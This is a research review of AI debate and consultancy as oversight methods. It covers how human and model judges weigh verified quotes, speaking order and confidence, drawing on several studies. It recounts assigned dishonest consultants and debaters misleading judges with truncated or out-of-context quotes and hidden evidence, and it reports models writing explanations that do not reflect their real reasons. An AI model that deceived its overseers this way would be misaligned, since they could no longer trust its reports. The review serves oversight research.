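People can't judge the same debate a second time without being influenced by the first, so researchers have to show each order to a different group. They need both orders for every question. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows what goes wrong when researchers use only one order per question.

### Writing at the same time

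The New York debaters wrote simultaneously only for their opening statements, while Khan and colleagues' debaters did so in every round. The drawback of writing simultaneously throughout is that a debater can make a new claim in the final round that the opponent can't answer. But both debaters have this opportunity, and the last speech in a turn-taking debate also goes unanswered.

*When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of one strong and two weak models that took turns discussing a question and settled it by majority. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, its influence was 21 percentage points greater and the group was more accurate. Because no judge was involved, the order must have worked by changing what the later speakers said. Debaters with assigned answers can't change sides, so order should affect them less, though the first speaker could still determine which part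 of the story they debate.

Some effects of speaking first fade as the debate goes on. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic model discussed political topics in all six possible speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the attitudes of all three models moved towards the first speaker's side in the early rounds. By the concluding remarks, each model's attitude tended to be the same whichever model had started. The researchers still had the neutral model speak first in their main experiment.

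Simultaneous writing removes the advantage of replying but not the effect of reading order, so it works best combined with swapping the order of the speeches. It also makes the swap possible, because in a turn-taking debate the second speech may answer the first, and swapping them would make the judge read the reply before the speech it answers.

### The order of the quotes

None of these experiments changed the order of the quotes themselves. When Khan and colleagues swapped the sides, each debater's quotes moved with the rest of the argument. We therefore don't know whether a decisive quote has more effect in the first round or the last, or whether a judge overlooks it in the middle of a long argument.

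Order effects would be simplest to test in debates that contain only quotes, because researchers could move a passage without separating it from an argument or a reply. They could keep the same passages on each side and change only where the most important one appears. Judges in the New York study could partly avoid order effects because the side panel showed the quotes in story order, which neither debater had chosen.

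## Do judges notice when a genuine quote does not prove the claim?

Judges sometimes notice when a genuine quote does not prove the claim, usually because an opponent or their own questions have revealed the text around it. A judge who sees only the passages one side selected may suspect that something is missing without being able to tell what. Nobody has a good estimate of how often judges accept a genuine quote that does not support the claim. Researchers have mostly studied transcripts of debates that judges got wrong, so they can miss cases where a judge reached the right verdict on bad evidence.

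The difference between a genuine quote and a supported claim also matters outside debate, in systems such as GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Software can verify a quote by matching words, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the answer.

### One quote in four sessions

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of four sessions on the same question, one from each version of their experiment. They chose these transcripts for being interesting, so the transcripts show how a quote can mislead a judge but not how often this happens.

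The story, *The Cool War*, is a spy farce in which a Russian agent called Pashkov and an American colonel keep having surgery to look like each other. The question is why Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

Before the sale, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." On its own, this looks like a plain statement of the wrong answer. But Pashkov is talking to customers he is about to betray. During the same meeting he pockets one of their invoices, and he later leaves it in a stolen car to incriminate them. Debaters used the line about a disturbance in all four sessions:

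| Session | Who quoted the line | What they said it showed | Rounds | Judge's final probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | The side with the wrong answer | Pashkov wanted to harm the Americans | 3 | 99% |
| Consultancy with a person | A consultant with the wrong answer | The same | 11 | 40% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | Both sides | A diversion, or a wish to harm the Americans | 7 | 65% |
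| Consultancy with GPT-4 | A consultant with the right answer | Pashkov was using the Cubans as scapegoats | 3 | 99% |

In the debate between people, the judge started at 50% on the right answer. The debater defending it quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested with a cache of arms, and their complaint that "a fat little Russian" had framed them. The opponent quoted the line about a disturbance. The judge dropped to 30%, wrongly believing that the first debater's evidence had not mentioned arms. The judge also asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and the first debater quoted Pashkov giving his hospital gown size as "short and fat". The opponent quoted some friendly talk over cigars and called it clear proof of a Soviet-Cuban alliance against America. The judge rose to 60%, asked the first debater how the framing had worked, and asked the opponent for the whole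 passage around the sale.

In its reply, the first debater quoted Pashkov dropping the invoice in the stolen car and pointed out that the opponent's conversation came earlier in the story. The opponent filled in the passage as requested, quoting the moment when the invoice goes into Pashkov's pocket. The judge then moved to 99% confidence in the right answer, explaining that all the evidence for it came later in the story than the opponent's evidence and that the opponent had not contested any of it.

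In the consultancy where both consultant and judge were human, the judge saw much of the same material and got the answer wrong. The consultant relied on the line about a disturbance and repeated it whenever the judge asked for proof of Pashkov's intentions. After four speeches, the judge asked what a dishonest debater would quote to support the other answer. The consultant quoted the report of the arrests but presented it as Pashkov learning that his partners had been caught, and ended the quote a few dozen words before the Cubans' complaint about being framed. The judge then moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer.

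The judge went back to 50% and kept looking for what was missing, asking for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500, but the sale happens in neither passage. The judge finally put 60% on the wrong answer and remarked that evidence might be hidden. Because the judge stayed unsure, the score was only about 0.3 points lower than it would have been at 50%.

The consultant had also quoted the line about the pocketed invoice, in the middle of a long exchange about ammunition, but the judge never asked about it. In the debate, the same line mattered because the other side had explained what Pashkov did with the invoice. So a quote sometimes needs an argument to be useful, even though GPT-4-Turbo did best with quotes alone in the ablation.

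The two GPT-4 debaters used the same quotes to argue for opposite answers. Both quoted the line about a disturbance and, later, a guard's report of the stolen car and the invoice. The debater with the wrong answer said that framing the Cubans added to the trouble near the United States, although the car was in Stockholm. The judge asked each side to explain why its interpretation was better, but the answers mostly repeated the original claims. The judge stayed at 50% for six rounds and ended at 65% on the right answer, only five points above a starting guess of 60%.

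In the GPT-4 consultancy, the judge reached the right answer with little support from the quotes. The consultant offered the line about a disturbance as evidence that Pashkov did not mean to make trouble for the Americans, which is nearly the opposite of what the line means. When the judge asked for more about Pashkov's real plan, the consultant quoted three passages about smuggling a writer to Stockholm, none of which mentions the Cubans or the arms. The judge's confidence then rose from 50% to 99%, with no written explanation. The judge may have reasoned that a spy with such an elaborate plan would need a scapegoat, but the quotes did not prove this.

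### Quotes that stop too soon

In another consultancy, the judge exposed a misleading quote by asking for the words around it. In *Muck Man*, people can become "changelings", whose bodies are altered so they can live on other planets. The question is what the main benefit of becoming one seems to be. The right answer is efficient labour and reduced prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

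The consultant's first speech ended with the fragment "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked what these advantages were and how to tell that they had nothing to do with labour. The consultant replied that the whole paragraph was about developing powers, and supplied only the beginning of the sentence. After the fifth speech, the judge put 75% on the wrong answer.

The judge then used the position numbers beside the quotes to ask for each missing passage. According to the sentence before the fragment, people on Mars could work more efficiently with redesigned lungs, so the advantages were for work. The consultant also supplied the text after the fragment, but in two pieces with seven words missing between them. The judge insisted on seeing those words, which were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge moved to 90% on the right answer and later commented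 on the consultant's "dodginess around the quotes".

This took nine speeches, and Michael and colleagues describe the outcome as atypical for a consultancy. It also depended on the position numbers, because a judge who sees only that a quote is marked as verified cannot notice a seven-word gap.

Judges can also overlook a mismatch that is visible in the quotes they already have. In *The Avenger*, Robert, a superhuman, kills a man named Peter. One debater correctly argued that Robert has feelings about the killing despite his logical nature, and quoted his remark that a tear was running down his cheek. The opponent quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic" who does not comprehend hate, fear, joy or love. But Robert says this to Peter before killing him, and the question was about the scene in which Peter is already dead. The judge put 70% on the wrong answer and ended the debate after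 one round, before the first debater could point this out.

In a debate about *Stalemate in Space*, the judge noticed that a genuine quote did not prove the claim, and this led to the wrong verdict. The right answer was that Perat, an enemy nobleman, trusted Evelyn, a saboteur, because she had fooled him. The debater defending this answer claimed that a different woman had shot Evelyn's father, and quoted a genuine line about a woman prisoner. The judge noticed that the line came from after the shooting and did not place the prisoner at the scene. This criticism was fair, but the judge put 99% on the wrong answer even though who fired the shot had little to do with whether Perat trusted Evelyn.

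Michael and colleagues present this as a case where the honest debater decided to lie and was penalized for it. In the original debate proposal, a judge would automatically rule against any debater caught lying. The New York team dropped this rule because even honest debaters misread stories and make mistakes. Their judges still usually ruled strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. A misused quote is evidence that a debater is unreliable, but only indirect evidence that the debater's answer is wrong.

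### How an opponent helps

An opponent can expose a misleading quote most directly by quoting another passage from the story. The judge then doesn't have to guess what might be missing, as the judge in the *Cool War* consultancy had to. Even when the story contains nothing better to quote, an opponent can point out that a quote is irrelevant.

A debate about the story *Cosmic Yo-Yo* shows both. Michael and colleagues picked its transcript at random, so it is less likely than the others to be unusual. The debaters were asked what gave a woman called Starre the right to claim an asteroid. One quoted her saying that, by common law, asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them. The other argued that her grandfather had bought it for her. That debater's opening quotes were genuine but contained little more than characters' names.

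After the opening statements, the judge gave the right answer an 85% chance. The debater defending that answer then pointed out that the other side's quotes only contained names and did not connect anyone to a purchase. The judge asked for evidence that the grandfather had bought the asteroid. The opponent replied with a line about another rich man's asteroid wedding and an advertising slogan for people who want an asteroid in their backyard. The judge ended at 99%, noting that there was still no evidence of a purchase.

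When an opponent leaves a quote unanswered, the judge can take the silence as a concession. This was part of the judge's reasoning in the *Cool War* debate. But silence is informative only if the opponent would probably have answered a misleading quote.

How much a judge can learn from an opponent's silence about a quote depends on the opponent's skill. In a hypothetical example, an opponent challenges 90% of misleading quotes and 50% of sound ones. Silence is then five times as likely after a sound quote as after a misleading one. If the opponent challenges only 50% of misleading quotes, silence is equally likely after both, and the judge learns nothing from it.

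Michael and colleagues make a similar point about the original proposal, in which a judge could treat a failure to refute a claim as reliable proof of it. With weaker debaters, they suggest, judges could rule only for a side that has positively proved its case. This is safer but gives up much of the benefit of having an opponent. Their own debaters often left points unanswered. In 21% of the wrong verdicts in debates between people, the researchers identified a lack of response to the other side as one of the problems. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before the debaters had a chance to respond to anything.

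### What went wrong in the wrong verdicts

Both teams read the transcripts that led human judges to the wrong answer and labelled what went wrong. Michael and colleagues give only percentages for their debates and consultancies between people, but these correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies.

In the main test by Khan and colleagues, judges were wrong in 161 of 953 verdicts. Judges were 88% accurate in debates, so if there were about as many debates as consultancies, about 57 of these mistakes happened in debates and about 104 in consultancies. The table compares the most similar categories from the two studies.

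| What went wrong | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In debates, the side with the right answer used evidence poorly | 46% (11 of 24) | 67% (about 38 of 57) |
| In debates, the judge was inattentive | 38% (9 of 24) | 25% (about 14 of 57) |
| In consultancies, the judge failed to draw out the key evidence | 52% (13 of 25) | 74% (about 77 of 104) |

In both studies, the most common problem in debates was that the judge never saw the best evidence, which is a different failure from accepting a bad quote. A judge may have good reason to doubt the wrong side's quote and still find it more convincing than a weaker one from the right side. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, rather than the judges, limited accuracy. Michael and colleagues also expect better debaters to help, but point out that the side with the wrong answer would become more skilled too.

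Poor use of evidence was 21 percentage points more common in the later study, where the debaters were language models instead of people. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the earlier study had only 24 wrong verdicts. It would also fit with the models of 2023 being worse than people at choosing quotes.

In the New York study, 9 of the 24 wrong verdicts involved inattention, meaning that the judge missed a clear argument from the side with the right answer. An opponent who exposes a misleading quote helps only if the judge is paying attention. In another 7 wrong verdicts, the side with the wrong answer appealed to a false intuition the judge held. Judges may scrutinize a quote less when it fits what they already expect.

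Judges found it harder to uncover evidence in consultancies, where the consultant has no opponent. Consultants with the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. If they made up half of the 96 sessions, they account for about 19 of the 25 wrong verdicts. In 13 of those, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, so hiding evidence was involved in about two thirds of the successful deceptions. Judges said consultancies felt considerably harder to judge than debates because they could not tell whether a consultant was lying or hiding something.

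The percentages don't add up to 100% because one verdict could have several labels. Wrong verdicts in the New York study had about 2.4 labels each in debates and about 1.7 in consultancies. For example, a judge might miss a debater's clear argument in a debate where that debater had also chosen poor quotes. The figures therefore can't show how many mistakes would disappear if debaters chose better evidence.

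The labels also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who knew the right answer and could search the story for the best quote. That makes it easy to find a line that a debater should have used. Some of the mistakes were also not really the judges' fault, because the question was faulty in 13% of the wrong debate verdicts in the New York study.

Neither analysis can show how often judges accept a genuine quote that doesn't support the claim. Michael and colleagues used 15 categories of error, but none was specific to this mistake, which could fall under several of them, including inattention and false intuitions. More importantly, both teams examined only wrong verdicts. They would have missed cases like the GPT-4 consultancy about Pashkov, where the judge became 99% sure of the right answer after reading irrelevant quotes. To measure how often judges make this mistake, researchers would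 have to check whether the quotes supported the claims in a random sample of all sessions, including those with correct verdicts.

### Noticing bad reasoning from true facts

Liu and colleagues tested something similar in their detective-story experiment, using facts from a story instead of verified quotes. In the fallacy version, the debater used the same facts as in the ordinary debate but connected them to the conclusion with bad reasoning. One example in the researchers' instructions is the circular argument that a suspect's explanation was meant to mislead because it was dishonest. A participant who compared the facts with the conclusion might have noticed that the facts did not support it.

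After the verdict, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any biased debating, which side seemed more biased, and what kind of bias it was. Of the 76 people who read a debate with a fallacy, 18 (24%) identified the side that used it, and only 6 (8%) also chose the right description. That description was vague ("one selected reasoning shortcut" used as a recurring pattern), so some people who had seen the flaw may not have recognised it.

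Across all four manipulations, 88 of 297 participants (30%) correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose the manipulated side in 48% of their verdicts, compared with 63% for the other participants. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but it doesn't show that noticing the manipulation protected them. Participants answered the question about bias only after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a debater's case has a reason to describe that debater as the biased one.

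Many participants may also have been guessing. In the manipulated debates, 55% reported some biased debating, but 49% also did in the ordinary debates, which contained no manipulation.

Judges who identified the manipulated side were no better at finding the culprit (52% were right, compared with 51% of the others). This is roughly what we should expect, because the researchers manipulated the side accusing the real culprit as often as the other side. Distrusting the manipulated side helps when that side is wrong and hurts when it is right, much as it did in the *Stalemate in Space* debate.

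### Judges who cited physical evidence

Liu and colleagues also analysed 242 written explanations that participants chose to give for their verdicts. People whose main reason was physical evidence identified the culprit in 43 of 56 cases (77%). People who gave other reasons, such as opportunity or suspicious behaviour, did so in 86 of 186 (46%). This might suggest that judges do better when they concentrate on concrete evidence, but the result looks different in each story:

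| Story | Right when citing physical evidence | Right when citing something else |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond necklace | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| The missing quarterback | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| The other two stories together | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |

Nearly all the references to physical evidence came from the two stories in which judges did best overall, so part of the 31-point gap comes from differences between the stories. In the quarterback story, the people who cited physical evidence were slightly less accurate than the rest.

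The main clue against the culprit in the necklace story was the heel marks in the carpet, so judges persuaded by her accuser were likely to mention physical evidence. This explains the large gap in that story. Because a judge's explanation and verdict both came from the same decision, we can't conclude that telling other judges to look for physical evidence would have made them more accurate.

The other side's case in that story relied partly on a true fact that proved little. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace. One participant wrote that this gave a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet and chose the wrong side. Of the 13 people who relied mainly on opportunity, only 2 were right. Many judges seem to have treated the fact that the colonel could have carried the necklace as a reason to believe that he did.

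Citing physical evidence did not protect people from the manipulations either. In the manipulated debates, those who cited it sided with the manipulated debater in 31 of 45 cases (69%), compared with 62% of everyone who gave an explanation. People who named a flaw in a debater's reasoning sided with the manipulated debater less often, in 9 of 19 cases, but with so few cases that difference could be chance.

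### Do a model's reasons show that it used the quote?

A model judge may write that a quote decided its verdict, but that explanation is useful evidence only if the stated reason produced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether models' verdicts and explanations change when only a label does. Their judges were five small open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with seven to nine billion parameters. Each judge read a document and two summaries of it, chose the better summary and explained why.

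In most of the tests, the same model wrote both summaries, which had the same content in different words. The researchers labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as that of an older summarising program. In other versions, they swapped the labels, removed them, or replaced them with a credible-looking badge that carried no information. A judge that relied only on the texts should have given the same verdict for the same reasons each time, since the texts stayed the same.

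When the researchers first showed the swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time. Only the labels had changed, so any explanation of the new verdict that mentioned only the content of the summaries would have been incomplete. These judges may have been unusually easy to sway because neither summary was really better. A model can also change its answer after a correction simply because a different answer seems to be expected.

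Tapwal and colleagues found that explanations also changed when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distance between explanations with and without labels. The average distances were about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they interpret as substantial rewriting.

These averages are hard to believe. The distance is (1 − s)/2, where s is the similarity of the two explanations on a scale from −1 to 1, so an average distance of 0.78 means an average similarity of −0.56. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts would then have nearly opposite meanings, which would be strange. In a separate test, where the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the same measure gave only 0.14 to 0.18. Even a large distance would not necessarily mean that an explanation is false, because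 a judge can have several good reasons for a verdict and mention different ones each time.

The researchers also measured whether explanations moved towards the label's description. For Mistral, the most affected model, about 43% did so even though the verdict had not changed, and for three of the models the figure was 10% or less. This measure counts each explanation as closer to the description of either the favoured label or the opposite one, so a figure below 50% means that more explanations were closer to the opposite label. The results are therefore weak evidence that the labels were shaping the judges' reasons.

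The padding test gives a clearer sign that a judge's explanation can differ from the actual reasons for its verdict. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations that accompanied direct verdicts used language that matched the padding, for instance by treating extra length as useful detail. Yet the padding raised the share of verdicts for the longer summary by only 4 to 11 percentage points. A judge can therefore praise a feature that made no difference to its choice. Conversely, in earlier work that Tapwal and colleagues cite, Turpin and colleagues found that models often used a hidden cue to reach an answer without mentioning it in their reasoning.

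Tapwal and colleagues did not test quotes or debates, and they report no confidence intervals. The models they tested are also much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Their results are still a reason not to treat a judge's explanation as proof of how it used the evidence. A model may mention a verified quote because the quote influenced its verdict, or because it has learned to write explanations that cite evidence.

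### Changing the quote and keeping the argument

A more reliable method is to change the quote and see whether the verdict changes. Khan and colleagues removed all the quotes or changed their marks, while Liu and colleagues changed how a debater argued from the facts. Neither team replaced a quote with a different genuine one while keeping the debater's argument the same.

Researchers could use the Pashkov question for such a test. All the judges would read the claim that Pashkov wanted to harm the Americans, some alongside his line about a disturbance and others alongside his remark about his gown size, which is just as genuine but irrelevant. Judges who check what a quote proves should find the second version less convincing. If both versions were equally persuasive, the judges would probably be relying on the debater's account of the evidence.

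The opponent's speeches would have to be the same in both versions and could not discuss the quote, since an opponent who pointed out the mismatch would be checking the quote for the judge. Researchers could then add the opponent's objection in a third version to measure how much it helps. They would also need to make the swap on both sides of each question. Otherwise, a judge who distrusted every unusual quote would look accurate whenever the irrelevant quote was offered for the wrong answer.

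## Do human and language-model judges weigh the same debate differently?

Judging a set of debates again with one quote swapped for another would take weeks with human judges and perhaps an afternoon with a language model, so researchers run most tests of judging on models. The results apply to people only if people and models weigh debates the same way, and often they don't. In 2023, people were more accurate than the best model judges, especially when only one side had chosen the quotes. Newer models match people's accuracy on some tasks, but a person and a model with equal accuracy still disagree about many claims.

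### Accuracy in the hidden-passage task

Khan and colleagues tested people and models in three conditions:

| What the judge reads | People | Best model judge | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| A consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 |
| A debate | 88% | 76% | 12 |

Debate raised the accuracy of both human and model judges by 28 points over reading the question alone. On these figures, people were no better than the model at using a debate, but they started with a higher score. However, people's 60% score without a debate comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, and wording that gave away the answer in a few of them could explain why people scored above the 50% expected from guessing. If people would have scored 50% on the main questions without a debate, then debate raised their accuracy by 38 points.

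The accuracy gap between human and model judges was twice as large in consultancy, where one expert chooses every quote, as in debate. The model's 54% accuracy in consultancy is an average over truthful and untruthful consultants, so the model accepted a truthful consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often than an untruthful one's. For people, the difference was 56 points. People did about as well when GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the consultant as when they asked their own questions, so their advantage came from how they read the transcript.

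This difference does concern the weighing of quotes, since the judge must decide how much a one-sided selection proves. In the ablation, the model judged consultancies more accurately when it saw only quotes, so the consultant's account of the passages seems to have given it more trouble than the passages themselves. People were harder to persuade without evidence. Khan and colleagues attribute just 14% of the wrong human verdicts in consultancies to judges siding with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence.

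The human judges were a selected group with weeks of practice, so an average person might not do as well. The best model judge of 2023 is a poor guide to current models, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a 2026 model on stories hidden from the judge.

### Confidence

Khan and colleagues also measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence on the transcripts that people had judged. People were underconfident in debates, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. When they read finished debates, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their answers, and 94% of those answers were right. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in every format. In consultancies, even its most confident verdicts were not especially accurate.

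The difference between the two measurements exaggerates the contrast. People could not report confidence above 95%, so a person who was certain and always right would still look underconfident. The model's figures could exceed 95% because they are the probabilities it assigned to its single-letter answers, not confidence levels it stated. GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated on debates in which a human judge had asked questions, probably because the questions revealed what that judge was thinking.

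Human judges can also be overconfident. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. They were overconfident in both formats, mostly when they reported more than 80% confidence. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancies.

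In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public about little-known developments in science and technology. After reading a debate, participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% at the same threshold in the hidden-passage task. The study's scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a rating of 75 did not necessarily mean a 75% probability of being right.

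The hidden-passage judges may have been more cautious because they had training, had no opinions about an obscure story, and could see marks identifying the genuine quotes. Removing the marks for half the judges would show whether the marks affect confidence, but so far researchers have measured only their effect on a model's accuracy.

### Which debaters persuade them

In January 2024 Khan and colleagues gave their human judges debates and consultancies by GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, two models weaker than GPT-4-Turbo. With model judges, Claude had an Elo rating of 79 and GPT-3.5 had one of −60, so Claude should win about 69% of the debates between them. With human judges, however, the two models produced very similar results. Both were less persuasive as consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and judges were less accurate after their debates than after GPT-4-Turbo's. The researchers concluded that different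 things persuade people and models.

That conclusion may be right, but this trial is weak evidence for it. Each debater argued against a copy of itself, so the debates measured how often people found the truth, not which model they would have preferred in a direct contest. The consultancies measured persuasion more directly, but if the team divided its 519 judgements evenly, each model received only about 130 in each format, too few to rule out a difference of several points.

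The trial also does not show what people and models responded to. Claude and GPT-3.5 both invented more quotes than GPT-4-Turbo, and a person who dismisses a debater after one yellow quote might rate the two equally. But Claude and GPT-3.5 could just as well have differed from GPT-4-Turbo in prose quality.

Model judges disagree with one another about debaters too. In the tests by Kenton and colleagues, the small model Gemma 7B did relatively better as a debater when the judge was Gemini 1.0 Pro than when it was the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they prefer writing from their own family of models. Elo ratings from one model judge may therefore not predict another model's preferences, and are even less likely to predict a person's.

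### Judge strength and the number of rounds

When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to several models, the more capable ones judged more accurately, but in consultancy, capability made little difference. A stronger judge can make better use of two competing selections of quotes, but it cannot weigh a passage that a lone consultant left out.

Debate only partly made up for not being able to read the story. On the questions used in the human trial, the best model judge was right 75.6% of the time after a debate and 92.5% of the time with the whole text. Debate therefore closed roughly 60% of the accuracy gap between reading nothing and reading the whole story.

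Extra rounds lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in debates but raised it in consultancy, because truthful and untruthful consultants both became less persuasive as the judge asked more questions. Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three and found no significant difference. These results concern following an argument in general more than weighing quotes. They also can't be compared with human results, because no one has shown people the same debates at different lengths.

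### Three tasks with hidden texts

Kenton and colleagues checked whether the results on QuALITY stories held for other texts. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, choosing the best of four drafts each time. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. As in the earlier study, software marked the extracted passages.

| Task | What only the debaters can read | Limitation |
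|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | A long story | The opening arguments may already settle many questions |
| BoolQ | A short Wikipedia article | The judge may know the answer without any passage |
| GPQA-extractive | An expert's explanation of the right answer to a hard science question | The explanation supports only one side |

Over the three tasks combined, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and stronger judges were generally more accurate. All four judges did best when they could read the full text themselves, even Gemma 7B, the only judge that debate had not helped. So Gemma could use evidence when it read the text directly, but could not extract it from a debate between two stronger models.

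Much of debate's lead over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. When the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, that answer was right 88% of the time on these tasks. In those cases, judges did better with consultancy than with the equivalent form of debate, because agreeing with the consultant was usually correct. When the model had chosen wrongly, they did much better with debate. The better format therefore depends on whether the aim is a high average score or catching the expert's mistakes.

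The study had no human judges, but its review of errors suggests a difference. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and in 11 the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. In debates about stories, Khan and colleagues found invalid logic in only 2% of the wrong human verdicts, and the usual problem was poor quotes from the honest side. The puzzle errors show that a judge can fail even with all the necessary evidence in view, but they don't show that people reason better, because the puzzles demanded much more logic than the stories did.

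In the more recent *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), model judges weaker than the debaters answered expert-level questions with no hidden text. After a standard debate they were right 49.2% of the time, which is about as accurate as guessing, since they were choosing mainly between two answers. These judges lacked subject knowledge, which is a different handicap from lacking a passage that a debater can quote.

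### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

By 2025, model judges had matched people's accuracy in at least one setting. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. For some tests, the researchers gave GPT-4o a persona that matched a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about the disease. Accuracy then rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters knew the persona and could tailor their arguments to it.

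Yet GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judge on only 67.9% of the debated claims. Two judges with these accuracies would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated, so the actual agreement was only about 10 points higher. With a persona, the model judged more accurately, but its agreement with the person it was supposed to imitate was slightly lower, at 66.1%.

In consultancy, the persona did increase agreement, from 52.2% to 64.7%. The persona may have taught the model which consultants a particular person would believe when no opponent could reply. These numbers would be easier to interpret alongside how often two people agree about the same claim. Some disagreement may also come from differences between the transcripts, since a judge's questions affect what the debaters write next.

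The debaters in that study could cite sources, but the experiment did not vary the citations. It therefore shows that people and models reach different verdicts, but not that they weigh citations differently. Prior beliefs are an obvious alternative explanation. The hidden-passage task largely rules them out by using obscure fiction.

The study by Carro and colleagues, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated without hidden texts, also centers on beliefs. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

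The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast than these numbers support. About half the people began with a false belief about the topic, so they had plenty of room to improve, while the larger models already knew most of the answers and had more room to get worse. The researchers also put a false belief into the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then went from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. A model that keeps such a belief may be obeying its instructions rather than misjudging the arguments.

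*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model judges without asking who was right. In the study, 23 models rated 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech under similar instructions. Some models agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another, and models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worst. The strong models ranked speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. One version of Qwen gave human experts' speeches about 4, in line with the human raters, but gave speeches by the old model GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' scores.

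Harsh scores matter less when a judge only has to pick a winner, but they could matter a great deal when researchers use the size of a model's preference, as in best-of-N selection. Part of the contrast comes from averaging, because the mean of 15 people's ratings hides the extreme scores some of them gave. The speeches had no marked quotes and no opponent, so the study didn't test how either group checks evidence.

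### Checking what a debater points to

The code and logic study by Elasky and colleagues is more relevant to the question of evidence, although it had no human judges. The researchers concluded that debate helps only when the judge checks the critic's claims and the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Both conditions held in the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, and both failed in the other two. With only five pairs, we can't tell whether either condition would be enough alone.

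A case reported by Elasky and colleagues shows what checking involves. A program had to build a tree, a branching network of n points. Each point's count was the point itself plus every point below it, and the counts had to add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the model judge traced the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the true minimum and suggested testing three points with a total of 3. The judge worked out that three points need a total of at least 5 and changed its verdict.

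In the other case, a program gave the wrong result when its input was zero, and the critic identified that input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the program contained no such code. The judge then confidently dismissed the critic's correct objection on that basis.

A judge who cannot see the passage could likewise read more into a verified quote than its words support. But the judge in the code study had the entire program and could have checked the objection completely, which is impossible with only one sentence of a story.

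### Can a model stand in for a person?

The case for using a model in place of human judges is weak for questions about the marks on quotes, length and order. There is no human result to compare with GPT-4-Turbo's response to relabelled quotes, and people see the marks as colours, while models see them as tags. Models also differ so much in their response to length that the choice of model could decide the answer.

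The effect of order is the clearest warning against using model judges to predict human ones. In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, order affected people and models in opposite directions, although four stories are too few to establish that the two have opposite biases.

Recent models also respond more to some of these cues than to others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports results for a group of 2026 language models that compared or graded answers. For the median model, adding a sign of authority changed 22% of verdicts, changing the order of the answers changed 7%, and repeating the task unaltered changed about 4%. In a separate set of questions, lengthening an answer changed 2%. The judge's own bias therefore seems more likely to affect an experiment on marks than one on length, at least with these models. Nobody gave people the same altered answers,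 so it remains unknown whether they would show the same pattern.

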